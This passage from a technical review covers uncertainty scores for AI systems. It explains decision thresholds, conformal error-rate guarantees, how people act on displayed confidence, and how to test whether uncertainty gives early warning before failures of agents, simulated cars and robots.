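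In our example, a wrong answer is the disease and a review is the treatment. The threshold is a 0.2 chance of error, so each unnecessary review offsets 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, of the benefit of catching an error. This matches the costs, since an unnecessary review wastes 2 and catching an error saves 10 − 2 = 8. Recalibrated A catches three errors with three unnecessary reviews, for a net benefit of 0.3 − 0.3/4 = 0.225. The net benefit is 0.125 for B, 0 for the original A, and 0.3 for perfect knowledge. Relative value and net benefit always rank predictors in the same order if the cases and costs are the same.

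A decision curve plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one is needed. Of two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer, one had the better AUROC, 0.67 against 0.61, but was somewhat miscalibrated, so a doctor couldn't choose between them from AUROC and calibration alone.

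### Guarantees on the error rate

Some users can't quantify the harm an error does but want to limit the error rate, for example to at most 5% of accepted answers. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an uncertainty score can rank wrong answers as more uncertain than correct ones without guaranteeing any particular error rate.

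Conformal risk control uses labelled cases to choose a threshold that keeps the expected loss on a new case below a target. The proof in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) requires that the loss be bounded and never rise as the threshold becomes stricter. The new case and the labelled cases must also be exchangeable, meaning every order in which they could arrive is equally likely. Distribution shift usually violates this condition.

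Suppose the loss is 1 if the system accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The average loss is then the generalised risk of Traub and colleagues, the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted. With n labelled cases, the method chooses the least strict threshold at which

(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

The added 1 allows for the new case being an error. With 99 cases and a target of 5%, the threshold may let through at most four errors. With only A's ten answers, even a threshold that lets through no errors gives 1/11, or 9%, so the method would have to reject everything.

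The error rate among accepted answers is harder to control because it can rise as the threshold becomes stricter. A's selective risk is 0.143 when the system accepts seven answers but 0.200 when it accepts five. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that a guarantee is still possible if removing one labelled case barely changes the result. The method estimates this change by resampling the data and makes the target stricter by the same amount.

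Angelopoulos tested it on ImageNet with 1,000 labelled images and a target accuracy of 90%. The estimated correction was only 0.006. Accuracy on accepted images was just below 90% without the correction and just above 90% with it.

This guarantee holds on average over many sets of labelled cases, so the error rate at one particular threshold may still exceed the target. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead requires an upper confidence bound on the error rate to be below the target, which limits how often the chosen threshold fails but takes more data. Even for a threshold fixed in advance, a user who wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% needs at least 59 accepted answers with no errors. A's top four answers are all correct, but at the same confidence level they are compatible with an error rate as high as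 53%.

A guarantee may also require rejecting many answers. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves that a system with error rate r must reject at least (r − α)/(1 − α) of its answers to meet a target error rate of α, however good its uncertainty score is. On a test of finding names in text, a language model with 72 billion parameters had an error rate of 0.24, so a target of 0.10 required rejecting at least 15.6% of its answers. For a model with 3 billion parameters and an error rate of 0.42, the minimum was 35.6%.

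An imperfect score requires more rejections than this minimum. With a target of 0.10, the formula gives 22% for A, but on these ten cases A has to reject 60% of its answers to meet the target, and B has to reject all of its answers.

### Target calibration error

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) measure how closely a system meets a chosen error rate. For each target rate, they use one set of questions to find the uncertainty threshold that accepts the most answers while meeting the target. They then measure the error rate among accepted answers on another set. The target calibration error (TCE) is the average absolute difference between the target and measured error rates, over targets from 5% to 30%. If the target is 10% and the system gets 18% of accepted answers wrong, the difference is 0.08.

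They tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on one set of trivia questions and two sets of biomedical questions. Three of the uncertainty scores were based on entropy or token probabilities. One of these, semantic entropy, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. The researchers also trained a correctness probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether its answer will be right. On the trivia questions, the better score for detecting errors depended on the model:

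| Model | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |

Semantic entropy failed when a model kept giving the same wrong answer. Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of almost zero. No entropy threshold can separate the right ones from the wrong ones, so the error rate can't fall below the rate within that group. The probe often gave the wrong ones higher risk scores than the right ones.

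This affected whether a system could meet strict targets. For Ministral on one of the biomedical sets, the entropy-based scores could bring the error rate down to 15% only by rejecting nearly everything. With a stricter target, the actual error rate stayed well above the target. Combining entropy with the probe brought the two closer. Across models and datasets, the combination usually improved both TCE and excess AURC, but it did not reliably improve the TCE of semantic entropy on the hardest questions.

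TCE treats error rates of 2% and 8% as equally far from a target of 5%, although most users would mind only the 8%. It also doesn't measure how many answers the system rejected, so it should be reported with coverage. Phillips and colleagues note that larger models may fail differently.

### Do people decide better when they see the uncertainty?

Chow's rule assumes that people act on probabilities as the calculation prescribes. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested this with 150 people deciding whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of a rain forecast and 175 deciding whether to approve loans. Recalibration reduced the ECE of the rain forecasts from 0.089 to 0.008 and that of the loan predictions from 0.064 to 0.006, but it barely changed how closely people's decisions followed the predictions.

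The researchers then adjusted the calibrated probabilities for the way people tend to perceive them. If people treat a stated 90% as 80%, for example, the system displays 90% when the calibrated probability is 80%. People's decisions followed the predictions more closely than with calibration alone, although they did not report more trust in the system. The displayed numbers were deliberately miscalibrated, so they would have scored worse on a calibration test. The study mainly measured trust and the correlation between predictions and decisions, so its main results don't show whether people made better decisions.

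Studies that measured accuracy have found little benefit. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw no uncertainty estimate, and others saw one for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word. Estimates for each word made people agree with the model more often, and estimates for each step made them less likely to check other sources. None of the three kinds reliably improved accuracy. The researchers did not select the estimates for quality, so better ones might have helped more.

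Another possible reason is that people and AI systems find the same cases hard. A low-confidence warning helps only if the person can do something better than accept the AI's answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people relied more on high-confidence recommendations, as they should. Their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence.

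Adapting the confidences to the people using them produced better results. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), 703 people played a card game with help from an AI system. They did better when its confidence was more closely aligned with their own. Adjusting the AI's confidences so that they were calibrated at each level of the players' confidence improved both the alignment and the results. The experiment suggests that calibration over all cases may be too weak a requirement when a person makes the final decision, although a card game is much simpler than a medical diagnosis.

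An AI's uncertainty can also determine who makes the decision, so that nobody has to interpret the number. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study of 227 radiologists in which AI assistance did not improve diagnostic accuracy on average, and uncertain AI recommendations made it worse. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, proposes that the AI handle the cases on which it is confident. Doctors would handle the rest and see the AI's advice only when they are unsure.

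In *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (2025), Verboom and colleagues tested a similar division of work on Dutch breast-screening records. The AI decided alone when it was confident, and two radiologists read the scan when it was not. The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI approach with uncertainty quantification for mammography reading* reports that the data covered 41,469 examinations, which the researchers split into two groups to set the thresholds. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025) reports that the arrangement would have cut the radiologists' workload by 38%, with cancer detection and recall rates similar to those of standard practice. Because the study used past records, it could not test whether radiologists would read differently if they saw only the cases the AI was unsure about.

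## How to test whether a warning comes before a failure

An uncertainty score computed after a robot's or agent's run has ended helps a user decide whether to accept the result. If the score is computed during the run and rises early enough, someone could step in before the run fails.

A score can identify failed runs without warning of failure early enough to prevent it. Suppose an agent always apologizes at the end of failed runs and never apologizes at any other time. A score that counts apologies in the complete transcript would have an AUROC of 1, but it couldn't help prevent a failure because the apology comes only at the end of the run.

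A test of early warning has five steps:

1. Define the failure onset, the moment from which a run counts as having failed.
2. Compute the uncertainty score at each moment from what has happened up to then.
3. Fix an alarm rule, such as raising an alarm the first time the score exceeds a threshold.
4. Set the threshold on successful runs that play no other part in the test.
5. On new runs, report the share of failures caught before onset, the share of successful runs with a false alarm, and the distribution of lead times, the times between alarm and onset.

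### When does a failure begin?

In some tasks, a physical event marks the onset. In *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026) predict when highway drivers will change lanes. Predicting a lane change poses the same timing problem as predicting a failure, and the onset is the moment the car crosses into the next lane.

For software agents, the onset of failure is harder to define. Suppose an agent overwrites the only copy of a data file at step 12, gets its first error message at step 18 and abandons the task at step 30. An alarm at step 15 comes 15 steps before the end of the run and 3 steps before the first visible symptom, but 3 steps after the damage. Whether it counts as a warning depends on what the alarm is for, since the end of the run is a suitable onset if the aim is to save computing time, but the onset has to be step 12 if the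 aim is to protect the file.

*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) offers one way to find the step that caused a failure. It defines a decisive error as a step where acting correctly, and then completing the rest of the run correctly, would have turned the failure into a success. The earliest such step is the critical one. This definition assumes a correct run after the correction, but the agent being tested might still make other mistakes.

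Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, instead measured a coding agent's chance of success from intermediate steps of its failed runs. They restarted the agent many times from these steps and recorded how often it succeeded. If it succeeds in 60% of restarts from just before step 12 and in 10% of restarts from just after, step 12 lowered its chance of success by about 50 percentage points. They call the step with the largest drop the decisive step, and the first statistically significant drop the onset. The point of no return is the earliest step from which the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of success stays below 15%.

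This took an average of 331 restarts per run, so few testers could do it routinely. An easier method is to have a language model read the transcript and mark the first mistake, but Shen and colleagues found such labels unreliable. They had four language models label 47 failed runs. At 66% of the steps the models marked, the agent's chance of success did not drop. The models named the decisive step in only 7 of their 188 answers, though this count is less certain than the 66% because the researchers had their full number of restarts on both sides of the largest drop in only 13 of the runs.

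Labels that place the start of a failure too late make warnings look earlier than they are. In *When Evidence is Sparse* by Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), three language models rated how relevant each turn of a failed run was to its outcome. On average, the first highly relevant turn came between 59% and 84% of the way through the run, depending on the dataset. If that turn were taken as the start of the failure, an alarm halfway through a run would look early, even if the agent had started failing long before.

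### Computing the score and setting the threshold

A score can use information from later in the run without the tester noticing. For example, dividing each score by the highest value in the same run uses values that a monitor would not yet have. Smoothing over neighbouring steps has the same flaw if some of those steps come later. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), Huang, Hu and colleagues avoid this by giving their monitor neither later steps nor the total length of the run, although they use both to train and evaluate it.

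The alarm rule turns a sequence of scores into a decision. The simplest rule raises an alarm at the first score above a threshold, so a single noisy value can set it off. FIPER, the method Römer, Kobras and colleagues present in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), adds up the scores in a short window of recent steps and requires two different scores to exceed their thresholds at the same time. Such rules ignore brief spikes but may react later, so the tester has to evaluate the rule and the score together.

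The threshold has to limit false alarms per run, because every step is another chance for one. Suppose a threshold flags 1% of the steps in successful runs. If the steps were independent, about 39% of successful runs with 50 steps would contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Neighbouring scores are usually similar, so the real figure may be lower, but it can't be calculated from the per-step rate alone.

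Huang and colleagues take the highest score from each of n successful runs, sort these maxima from lowest to highest, and place the threshold just above number k, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − target false-alarm rate), rounded up

With 19 successful runs and a target of 10%, k is 18, so the threshold lies just above the second-highest maximum. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the other 19, its maximum is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has at most a 2 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold. With fewer than nine successful runs, k is larger than the number of runs and the method never raises an alarm.

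Successful runs are enough for this step because only they can produce false alarms. This helps in robotics, where causing failures on purpose can be dangerous. But as with conformal risk control, the guarantee holds only on average and can fail under distribution shift, so the tester needs to report both the target false-alarm rate and the rate on new runs. On one of the four benchmarks that Huang and colleagues used, the average rate was between 10.8% and 13.1%, above the 10% target.

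A threshold that changes during the run can allow for scores that are naturally higher at some stages, but it also has to control the false alarm rate over the whole run. Römer and colleagues point out that their guarantee doesn't cover a threshold set separately at each step. With that threshold, FIPER flagged 35% of successful runs, compared with 13% to 16% with two thresholds that the guarantee did cover. All of these rates exceeded the targets, which were 10% or less, perhaps because the test included unfamiliar situations.

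### Measuring lead time

An alarm can turn on, turn off and turn on again, so Kılınç and colleagues define two lead times. First-touch lead time runs from the first alarm to the onset. Sustained lead time runs from the start of the last unbroken alarm to the onset, and that alarm must still be on at the last moment before the onset. If an alarm turns on 7 seconds before the onset, turns off, and turns on again for the final 2 seconds, the first-touch lead time is 7 seconds and the sustained lead time is 2 seconds.

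Here are both lead times for five failed runs, in seconds:

| Failed run | First-touch lead time | Sustained lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | no alarm | no alarm |

The monitor catches four of the five failures, but a user also needs time to respond. If a person takes 3 seconds to understand the alarm and take control, the alarm in run 4 comes too late. The first alarm comes early enough in three of the five runs, and the sustained alarm in two. Kılınç and colleagues call this fraction the recall at a required lead. They plot it against the required lead so readers can look up the value for their own response time.

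First-touch lead time is the right measure if the first alarm triggers an action, such as stopping the robot. Sustained lead time matters more if an operator would dismiss an alarm that stops. Nobody can tell during a run whether the current alarm will last until the failure begins. A monitor that waits for, say, ten alarms in a row can approximate a sustained alarm, but the wait shortens the lead time. The tester then has to measure false alarms with the same rule. Kılınç and colleagues count a single threshold crossing as a false alarm, which is stricter than necessary for a system that acts only on lasting alarms.

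An average lead time can mislead, partly because testers count missed failures differently. In the table, the average first-touch lead time is 5.25 seconds over the four failures caught, and 4.2 seconds if the missed failure counts as 0. Leaving out missed failures can favour a monitor that catches only a few failures long in advance. Huang and colleagues count them as 0. But even that average doesn't show how many alarms came in time, since leads of 10 and 0 seconds have the same average as two leads of 5 seconds.

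A high detection rate does not make up for short lead times. One older method that Huang and colleagues tested caught every failure on three benchmarks, but its average lead was only 4% to 8% of the run. On the benchmark where the lead reached 8%, the average run had 15.5 steps, so the warning came little more than one step ahead. That may be enough time to block an agent's last command automatically, but not enough for a person to read the transcript.

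### Timestep-wise accuracy

Römer and colleagues combine accuracy and speed in one number, which they call timestep-wise accuracy. They divide the time of the first alarm by the maximum length of a run to get a normalised detection time between 0 and 1. Each caught failure earns 1 minus its detection time, and a missed failure earns 0. Then

timestep-wise accuracy = ½ × (share of successful runs without an alarm + average credit per failed run)

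Ordinary balanced accuracy gives every caught failure a credit of 1 however late the alarm comes, so a monitor can score well by waiting until the outcome is obvious. Detection time alone doesn't penalize false alarms, so a monitor that raises an alarm at the start of every run gets a perfect detection time of 0.

The table shows the results of four simple strategies when every failed run lasts until the time limit and every successful run finishes within 60% of it:

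| Strategy | Successful runs without an alarm | Average credit per failed run | Timestep-wise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always raise an alarm at once | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Never raise an alarm | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Flag exactly the failed runs, at the time limit | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Flag any run still going at 60% of the limit | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The first two strategies use no information about the run, so 0.5 is a sensible score for them. The third has a balanced accuracy of 1, but it never warns in time and also scores 0.5. The fourth is a timer that scores 0.7 without an uncertainty estimate, so a score above 0.5 doesn't show that the uncertainty estimate contributed anything.

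The measure also fixes how much early detection counts relative to avoiding false alarms. A monitor that raises no alarm on 90% of successful runs and catches 80% of failures halfway to the time limit scores ½ × (0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.65. A monitor that raises no alarm on only 50% of successful runs but catches 80% of failures immediately gets the same score. A warehouse manager who has to walk over to the robot after each alarm might prefer the first monitor, while a surgeon might prefer the second. Baidya and colleagues instead let the user choose the weight. They reward a correct prediction by α and penalise delay by 1 − α, so a larger α favours waiting for more evidence.

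Timestep-wise accuracy does not use the failure onset. If a robot drops a glass at 40% of the time limit and the alarm comes at 50%, the alarm still gets a credit of 0.5. Evaluators need lead times to see that it came too late.

### Looking only at runs that failed

Boettiger and Hastings (2012) show in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* that looking for warning signs by collecting failures and examining what happened before them can mislead. Ecologists had proposed that variance and autocorrelation (the similarity between successive measurements) rise as a lake or an animal population approaches a tipping point. Researchers often tested these signals on historical collapses.

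Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations that die out if their numbers fall below a critical level. They kept every parameter constant, so nothing was pushing the populations towards a tipping point, but 266 still collapsed by chance. For each of these, they measured whether variance and autocorrelation were rising just before the collapse, while the population was still above the critical level. Many of the collapsed populations had much stronger upward trends in these measures than otherwise identical populations that survived.

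The trends appeared because the researchers had selected populations that collapsed. A healthy population tends to return to its usual size after drifting away, so it can collapse by chance only through a quick series of changes in the same direction. During such a series, successive measurements resemble each other and lie far from the average, which raises both autocorrelation and variance.

Boettiger and Hastings argue that the collapses don't prove the warnings correct, because these populations were still likely to recover at the time of the forecast. Many others may drift just as far and return, but a study of collapses leaves them out. The fallacy gets its name from a similar mistake in court. Even if an innocent person has only a tiny chance of matching a description, a person who matches it may well be innocent, because a large city can contain several matches.

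For an AI system, the two probabilities that people confuse are P(rise | failure), the share of failed runs in which uncertainty rose, and P(failure | rise), the share of runs with rising uncertainty that failed. Suppose that 50 of an agent's 1,000 runs fail:

| | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty rose | 40 | 190 |
| Uncertainty did not rise | 10 | 760 |

P(rise | failure) is 40/50, or 80%, but P(failure | rise) is only 40/230, or 17%. An operator who stopped every run with rising uncertainty would stop nearly five successful runs for each failing one. The signal contains some information, because 17% is higher than the overall failure rate of 5%. If uncertainty also rose in 80% of the successful runs, P(failure | rise) would be 40/800, which is exactly 5%, and the signal would contain no information. Someone who examined only the 50 failed runs couldn't distinguish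 these two cases, because uncertainty rises in 40 of those runs in both.

Boettiger and Hastings recommend running experiments with many replicates and keeping every case, whatever its outcome. Developers of AI systems can usually do this more easily than ecologists, because they can run an agent on the same task many times and save all the transcripts.

### Leaving out false alarms

Even a study that records successful runs may leave them out when it measures how early the alarms came. In *TRACER* (2026), Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues propose an uncertainty score for agents that use tools and talk to a simulated customer. At each step, the score takes the strongest of several warning signs, including surprising words, repetition and mismatches between an action and its result. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on retail tasks, they report that the score flagged 97.3% of failures within the first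 fifth of the run, compared with 66.2% for semantic entropy, the best of the other methods they tested.

The researchers recorded threshold crossings only in failed runs, so these percentages don't show how often each method raised a false alarm. An alarm at the first step of every run would have flagged 100% of the failures. The researchers also chose a separate threshold for each method, based on its AUROC, so one method may have flagged failures earlier than another simply because its threshold was lower.

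Their other results allow a rough estimate of the false alarms. With the whole run available, the score had an AUROC of 0.673 for the same model and tasks. Suppose its ROC curve reaches a detection rate of 0.973 at a false-alarm rate of f. Lowering the threshold further can't lose any detections, so the curve stays at or above 0.973 from f to 1. The area under that part alone is at least 0.973 × (1 − f), and it can't exceed the total:

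0.973 × (1 − f) ≤ 0.673, so f ≥ 0.31

Catching 97.3% of failures with such a score therefore means flagging at least 31% of successful runs. The true figure is probably higher, because reaching that minimum requires a very odd score that detects no failures until it has flagged 31% of the successes. If a higher score always went with a higher chance of failure, the curve would never lie below the straight lines joining (0, 0), (f, 0.973) and (1, 1), where f is the share of successful runs flagged. The area under those lines is 0.9865 − 0.5f, so f would have to be at least 0.63.

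These figures are only indicative because the AUROC describes one score for the whole run, while the alarms came from a score that the researchers updated during the run. The running alarm's false-alarm rate could be higher or lower. Tayebati and colleagues could measure that rate by applying the same thresholds to the successful runs. Comparing how early different methods warn is also fair only if each method has the same false-alarm rate, as Huang and colleagues aimed to ensure.

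### Mistaking long runs or hard tasks for failing runs

A score that adds up uncertainty over all past steps tends to grow with time, so it can behave like the timer in the table above. Failed runs are often longer because the agent keeps trying. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that failed runs of two coding agents were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Römer and colleagues found that accumulated scores worked much better on robot tasks where failed runs lasted much longer, and that the scores raised the alarm late.

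A time limit can be a useful safeguard, but it doesn't need an uncertainty estimate. To find out whether the estimate adds anything, the tester can replace it with the number of steps taken so far and repeat the test. Averaging the score over recent steps, instead of summing it over all steps, also removes most of the effect of length.

The link between length and failure can reverse. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 coding agents and found that each agent took more steps when it failed than when it succeeded. But on tasks that only some agents solved, the agents that succeeded took more steps than those that failed. A score that mainly tracks length could therefore predict failure well in a test of one agent and poorly in a comparison of several agents on the same tasks.

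Differences in difficulty between tasks cause a similar problem. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the second 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within each task its AUROC is 0.5, because all ten runs have the same score.

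Such a predictor can help someone decide which tasks to give the agent, but not which of ten attempts at the same task to stop. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore recommend comparing failed and successful runs of the same agent on the same task. This requires repeated attempts, and only tasks that the agent sometimes fails and sometimes completes can be used. In their three main collections of runs, between 22% and 28% of model-task pairs had both outcomes.

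### Measuring progress as a percentage of the run

Studies often report how far through a run an alarm came, such as 20%, but nobody can calculate that percentage until the run has ended. Step 4 might be 20% of a 20-step run or 4% of a 100-step run, so a rule such as "check the score at 20% of the run" can't be used while the run is still going.

Reporting when an alarm occurs as a percentage of the run can also make alarms look earlier in long runs. If a monitor always raises its alarm at step 5, the alarm comes at 50% of a 10-step run and 10% of a 50-step run. If failed runs are longer than successful ones, their alarms will appear to come earlier even though they come at the same step.

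Comparing scores at the same percentage of each run creates a more serious problem, because it reveals how long each run will be. Suppose successful runs take 20 steps and failed runs take 50. At the halfway point, the tester compares step 10 of the successful runs with step 25 of the failed ones. Any score that grows with time will separate the two groups perfectly, even if it is the same in both at step 10.

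The test should compare runs after the same number of steps or seconds, using only the runs that are still going. The failure rate in this group changes over time. Suppose 80 of 100 runs succeed, 60 of them before step 40, and the other 20 runs fail at step 50. At step 40, 40 runs are still going and half of them will fail, so an alarm in every remaining run would be right half the time. A useful uncertainty score has to distinguish the runs that will fail from those that will succeed within that group.

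Percentages cause less trouble when their denominator is known in advance. Römer and colleagues divide detection time by the maximum length of a run, and *BAGEN* (2026), which tests whether agents recognise that they will fail, measures progress against a fixed budget. A monitor can calculate both percentages during the run. But the user still needs the lead time in steps or seconds to judge whether an alarm leaves enough time to respond.

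## Does uncertainty rise before failures? The evidence

Researchers have tracked uncertainty during runs of simulated cars, robots and language model agents. In cars and robots, uncertainty often rises a second or more before a failure, but few of the tests show how often it also rises in strange or difficult situations that end well. In agents that search the web for an answer, the usual uncertainty scores are poor predictors of the outcome until the run is almost over.

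### Simulated driving

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested whether uncertainty rises before a simulated car leaves the road. They trained ensembles of neural networks on images of sunny driving. Each network chooses a steering angle from a camera image, and the variance of the angles within an ensemble is the uncertainty score. They took the highest score in each one-second window and set the alarm threshold using scores from sunny runs.

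The test covered 265 occasions on which a car had left the road. Some happened in extreme conditions, such as snow at night, and some in milder rain, fog or snow. Others happened in sunshine, with driving networks that had deliberate faults. The table gives the share of failures for which an ensemble of 50 networks raised an alarm one, two and three seconds ahead:

| Cause of failure | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds |
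|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme conditions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate weather | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Faulty network in sunshine | 100% | 97% | 81% |
| Average | 100% | 99% | 84% |

At the simulated speed of 30 miles per hour, a car covers about 40 metres in three seconds. An ensemble of ten networks caught slightly more failures at that distance, 88% on average, but a larger share of its alarms were false.

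The weak point is how the researchers counted false alarms. According to their method description, they counted them only in sunny runs with a fault-free driving network, although a passage in the results describes precision as measured in anomalous conditions. If they used only sunny runs, an alarm in fog did not count as false even when the car stayed on the road. A fog sensor that went off throughout every foggy run would then catch every failure there at any lead time with no false alarms, matching the row of 100% reported for extreme conditions.

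The results for moderate weather are more informative. The fall from 100% to 70% suggests that in about three in ten failures, the score was below the threshold three seconds ahead and above it by the last second. A fog sensor would not behave like this, so uncertainty probably rose as these cars approached the edge. These figures don't show how often it rose and fell again while a car drove safely through the same weather.

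Weather cannot explain the alarms in sunshine, but the comparison is still uneven because the test left out stretches where a faulty network kept the car on the road, even though it may have steered erratically there too. The ensembles also scored images from earlier experiments in which other networks were driving, so their disagreement can't reflect the faulty network's own uncertainty. It more likely reflects unusual views of the road as the car drifts, which could still make it useful as a drift alarm.

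Grewal and colleagues also chose each method's threshold based on its results on these same failures, so all the methods look somewhat better than they would on new failures.

### Robots in familiar and altered conditions

A robot may succeed with an unfamiliar object or fail with a familiar one. To separate unfamiliarity from failure, a test needs four groups of runs: successes and failures in both familiar and altered conditions. Römer and colleagues compared all four when they evaluated FIPER. For example, they changed the size of the blocks that a robot had to sort or moved the target boxes.

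FIPER combines two scores. The first measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. Using only images from successful runs, FIPER trains one network to copy the outputs of another network whose weights are random and fixed. The copy is accurate on similar images and poor on others, so the mismatch between the two networks' outputs serves as the score.

The second score measures uncertainty about the robot's next movements. FIPER samples many possible movements and computes the entropy of the positions they lead to. Variance would be misleading when the robot has two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. Its sampled movements then form two tight clusters, which have high variance but low entropy.

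A score that only detected unfamiliarity would be higher for successes in altered conditions than for failures in familiar ones. Both of FIPER's scores were higher on average for the failures, and the gap was larger for the image score. But these averages cover whole runs, including the steps after a robot has already gone wrong, so they don't establish that the scores rose beforehand.

FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 0.78 across three simulated and two physical tasks. Its timestep-wise accuracy, which also rewards early detection, averaged 0.65. It caught 91% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 35%, and the first alarm came, on average, 30% of the way to the time limit.

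For every method, the researchers chose the window length and type of threshold that gave the highest timestep-wise accuracy on the test itself, but FIPER had two windows to adjust and the others had one. FIPER's timestep-wise accuracy was 0.61 and 0.62 with the two types of threshold that limit false alarms over a whole run, and its first alarms came at 45% and 47% of the time limit. The best competing method scored 0.60 with its own best settings.

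We can also compare FIPER with an imaginary detector that flags every altered run at the first step and never flags a familiar one. In the sorting task, the robot failed in 11% of 100 familiar runs and 43% of 300 altered ones. The detector would catch 129 of the 140 failures but also flag 171 of the 260 successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.63. Its timestep-wise accuracy would be the same, because all its alarms come at the start.

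| Simulated task | FIPER, balanced accuracy | FIPER, timestep-wise accuracy | Detector of altered conditions, both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Pushing a T-shaped object | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

FIPER's balanced accuracy is clearly higher than the imaginary detector's on two of the tasks, so it detects more than altered conditions. Its timestep-wise accuracy is higher on only one task, because its alarms come later.

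The two physical tasks raise FIPER's average considerably. Its balanced accuracy was 0.85 on folding a rope into a pretzel and 0.96 on pushing a chair under a table. All of these runs had altered conditions, so merely detecting an alteration would not have helped predict which runs would fail. But there were only 20 runs per task, and larger alterations may both look stranger and cause more failures.

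Some failures give no sign at the start. In the rope task, the researchers sometimes twisted the rope around its own axis, which made it spring back after the robot laid it down. The twist wasn't visible in the first camera images, so no score based on them could have predicted the failure.

### Scores from inside the robot's policy

A robot's policy is the network that chooses its movements. In *LM-X* (2026), Lou, Jing and colleagues trained a policy with about 6 billion parameters to predict, along with each movement, how far off that movement is likely to be. They tested this uncertainty estimate as a failure alarm on seven physical tasks, such as folding cloth and inserting a battery. The alarm sounds when uncertainty rises quickly at three steps in a row, so high but steady uncertainty does not trigger it. They set the threshold so that 10% of successful validation runs triggered the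 alarm.

Lead time is the time from the alarm to the start of the failure, measured over ten failed runs for each task. A policy trained only on data for the task had a mean lead time of 0.93 seconds. A policy first trained on more than 20,000 hours of robot recordings had a mean of 1.54 seconds, with averages for individual tasks between 1.39 and 1.85 seconds. That may be long enough for an automatic stop, but probably not for a person who first has to understand what is going wrong.

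A mean lead time doesn't show how many failures the alarm missed. The 10% false-alarm rate comes from the runs the researchers used to set the threshold, so the rate on new runs may differ. The extra training also changed how the robot moved, so the longer lead time may partly come from a different mix of failures.

One example from Lou and colleagues shows why a rise in uncertainty is hard to interpret. A robot had to pick up a small part and insert it into a slot. The alarm sounded while the robot aimed at the part and cleared once the robot had gripped it. The alarm sounded again as the insertion began and cleared when the tip was in place. Uncertainty rose at both delicate moments, but the robot succeeded each time. To find out whether a rise predicts failure, they could compare the same moment, such as the start of the insertion, in successful and failed runs.

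An uncertainty score can also depend on a setting that has nothing to do with the situation. Many recent policies use flow matching, which turns random noise into a movement through a series of small calculation steps. An existing method, BayesDiff, estimates how uncertainty about the network's weights builds up over these steps. Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coherent Moment Propagation* that, under standard assumptions, this estimate shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows.

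The error comes from treating the weights as if the policy drew new ones at every step. Suppose uncertainty about a weight shifts the movement by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1/T at each of T steps. The policy uses the same weight throughout, so the shifts all go the same way, and their total has a standard deviation of 1 and a variance of 1. If the shifts were independent, they would partly cancel, and the variance would be T × (1/T)² = 1/T. With 100 steps, that is 1% of the correct value.

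In a simple two-dimensional problem with 100 steps, BayesDiff's variance estimate was 1/46 of the variance the researchers measured over 4,000 sampled paths. Their own method, which tracks how the movement depends on the weights, came within 1% of the measured value.

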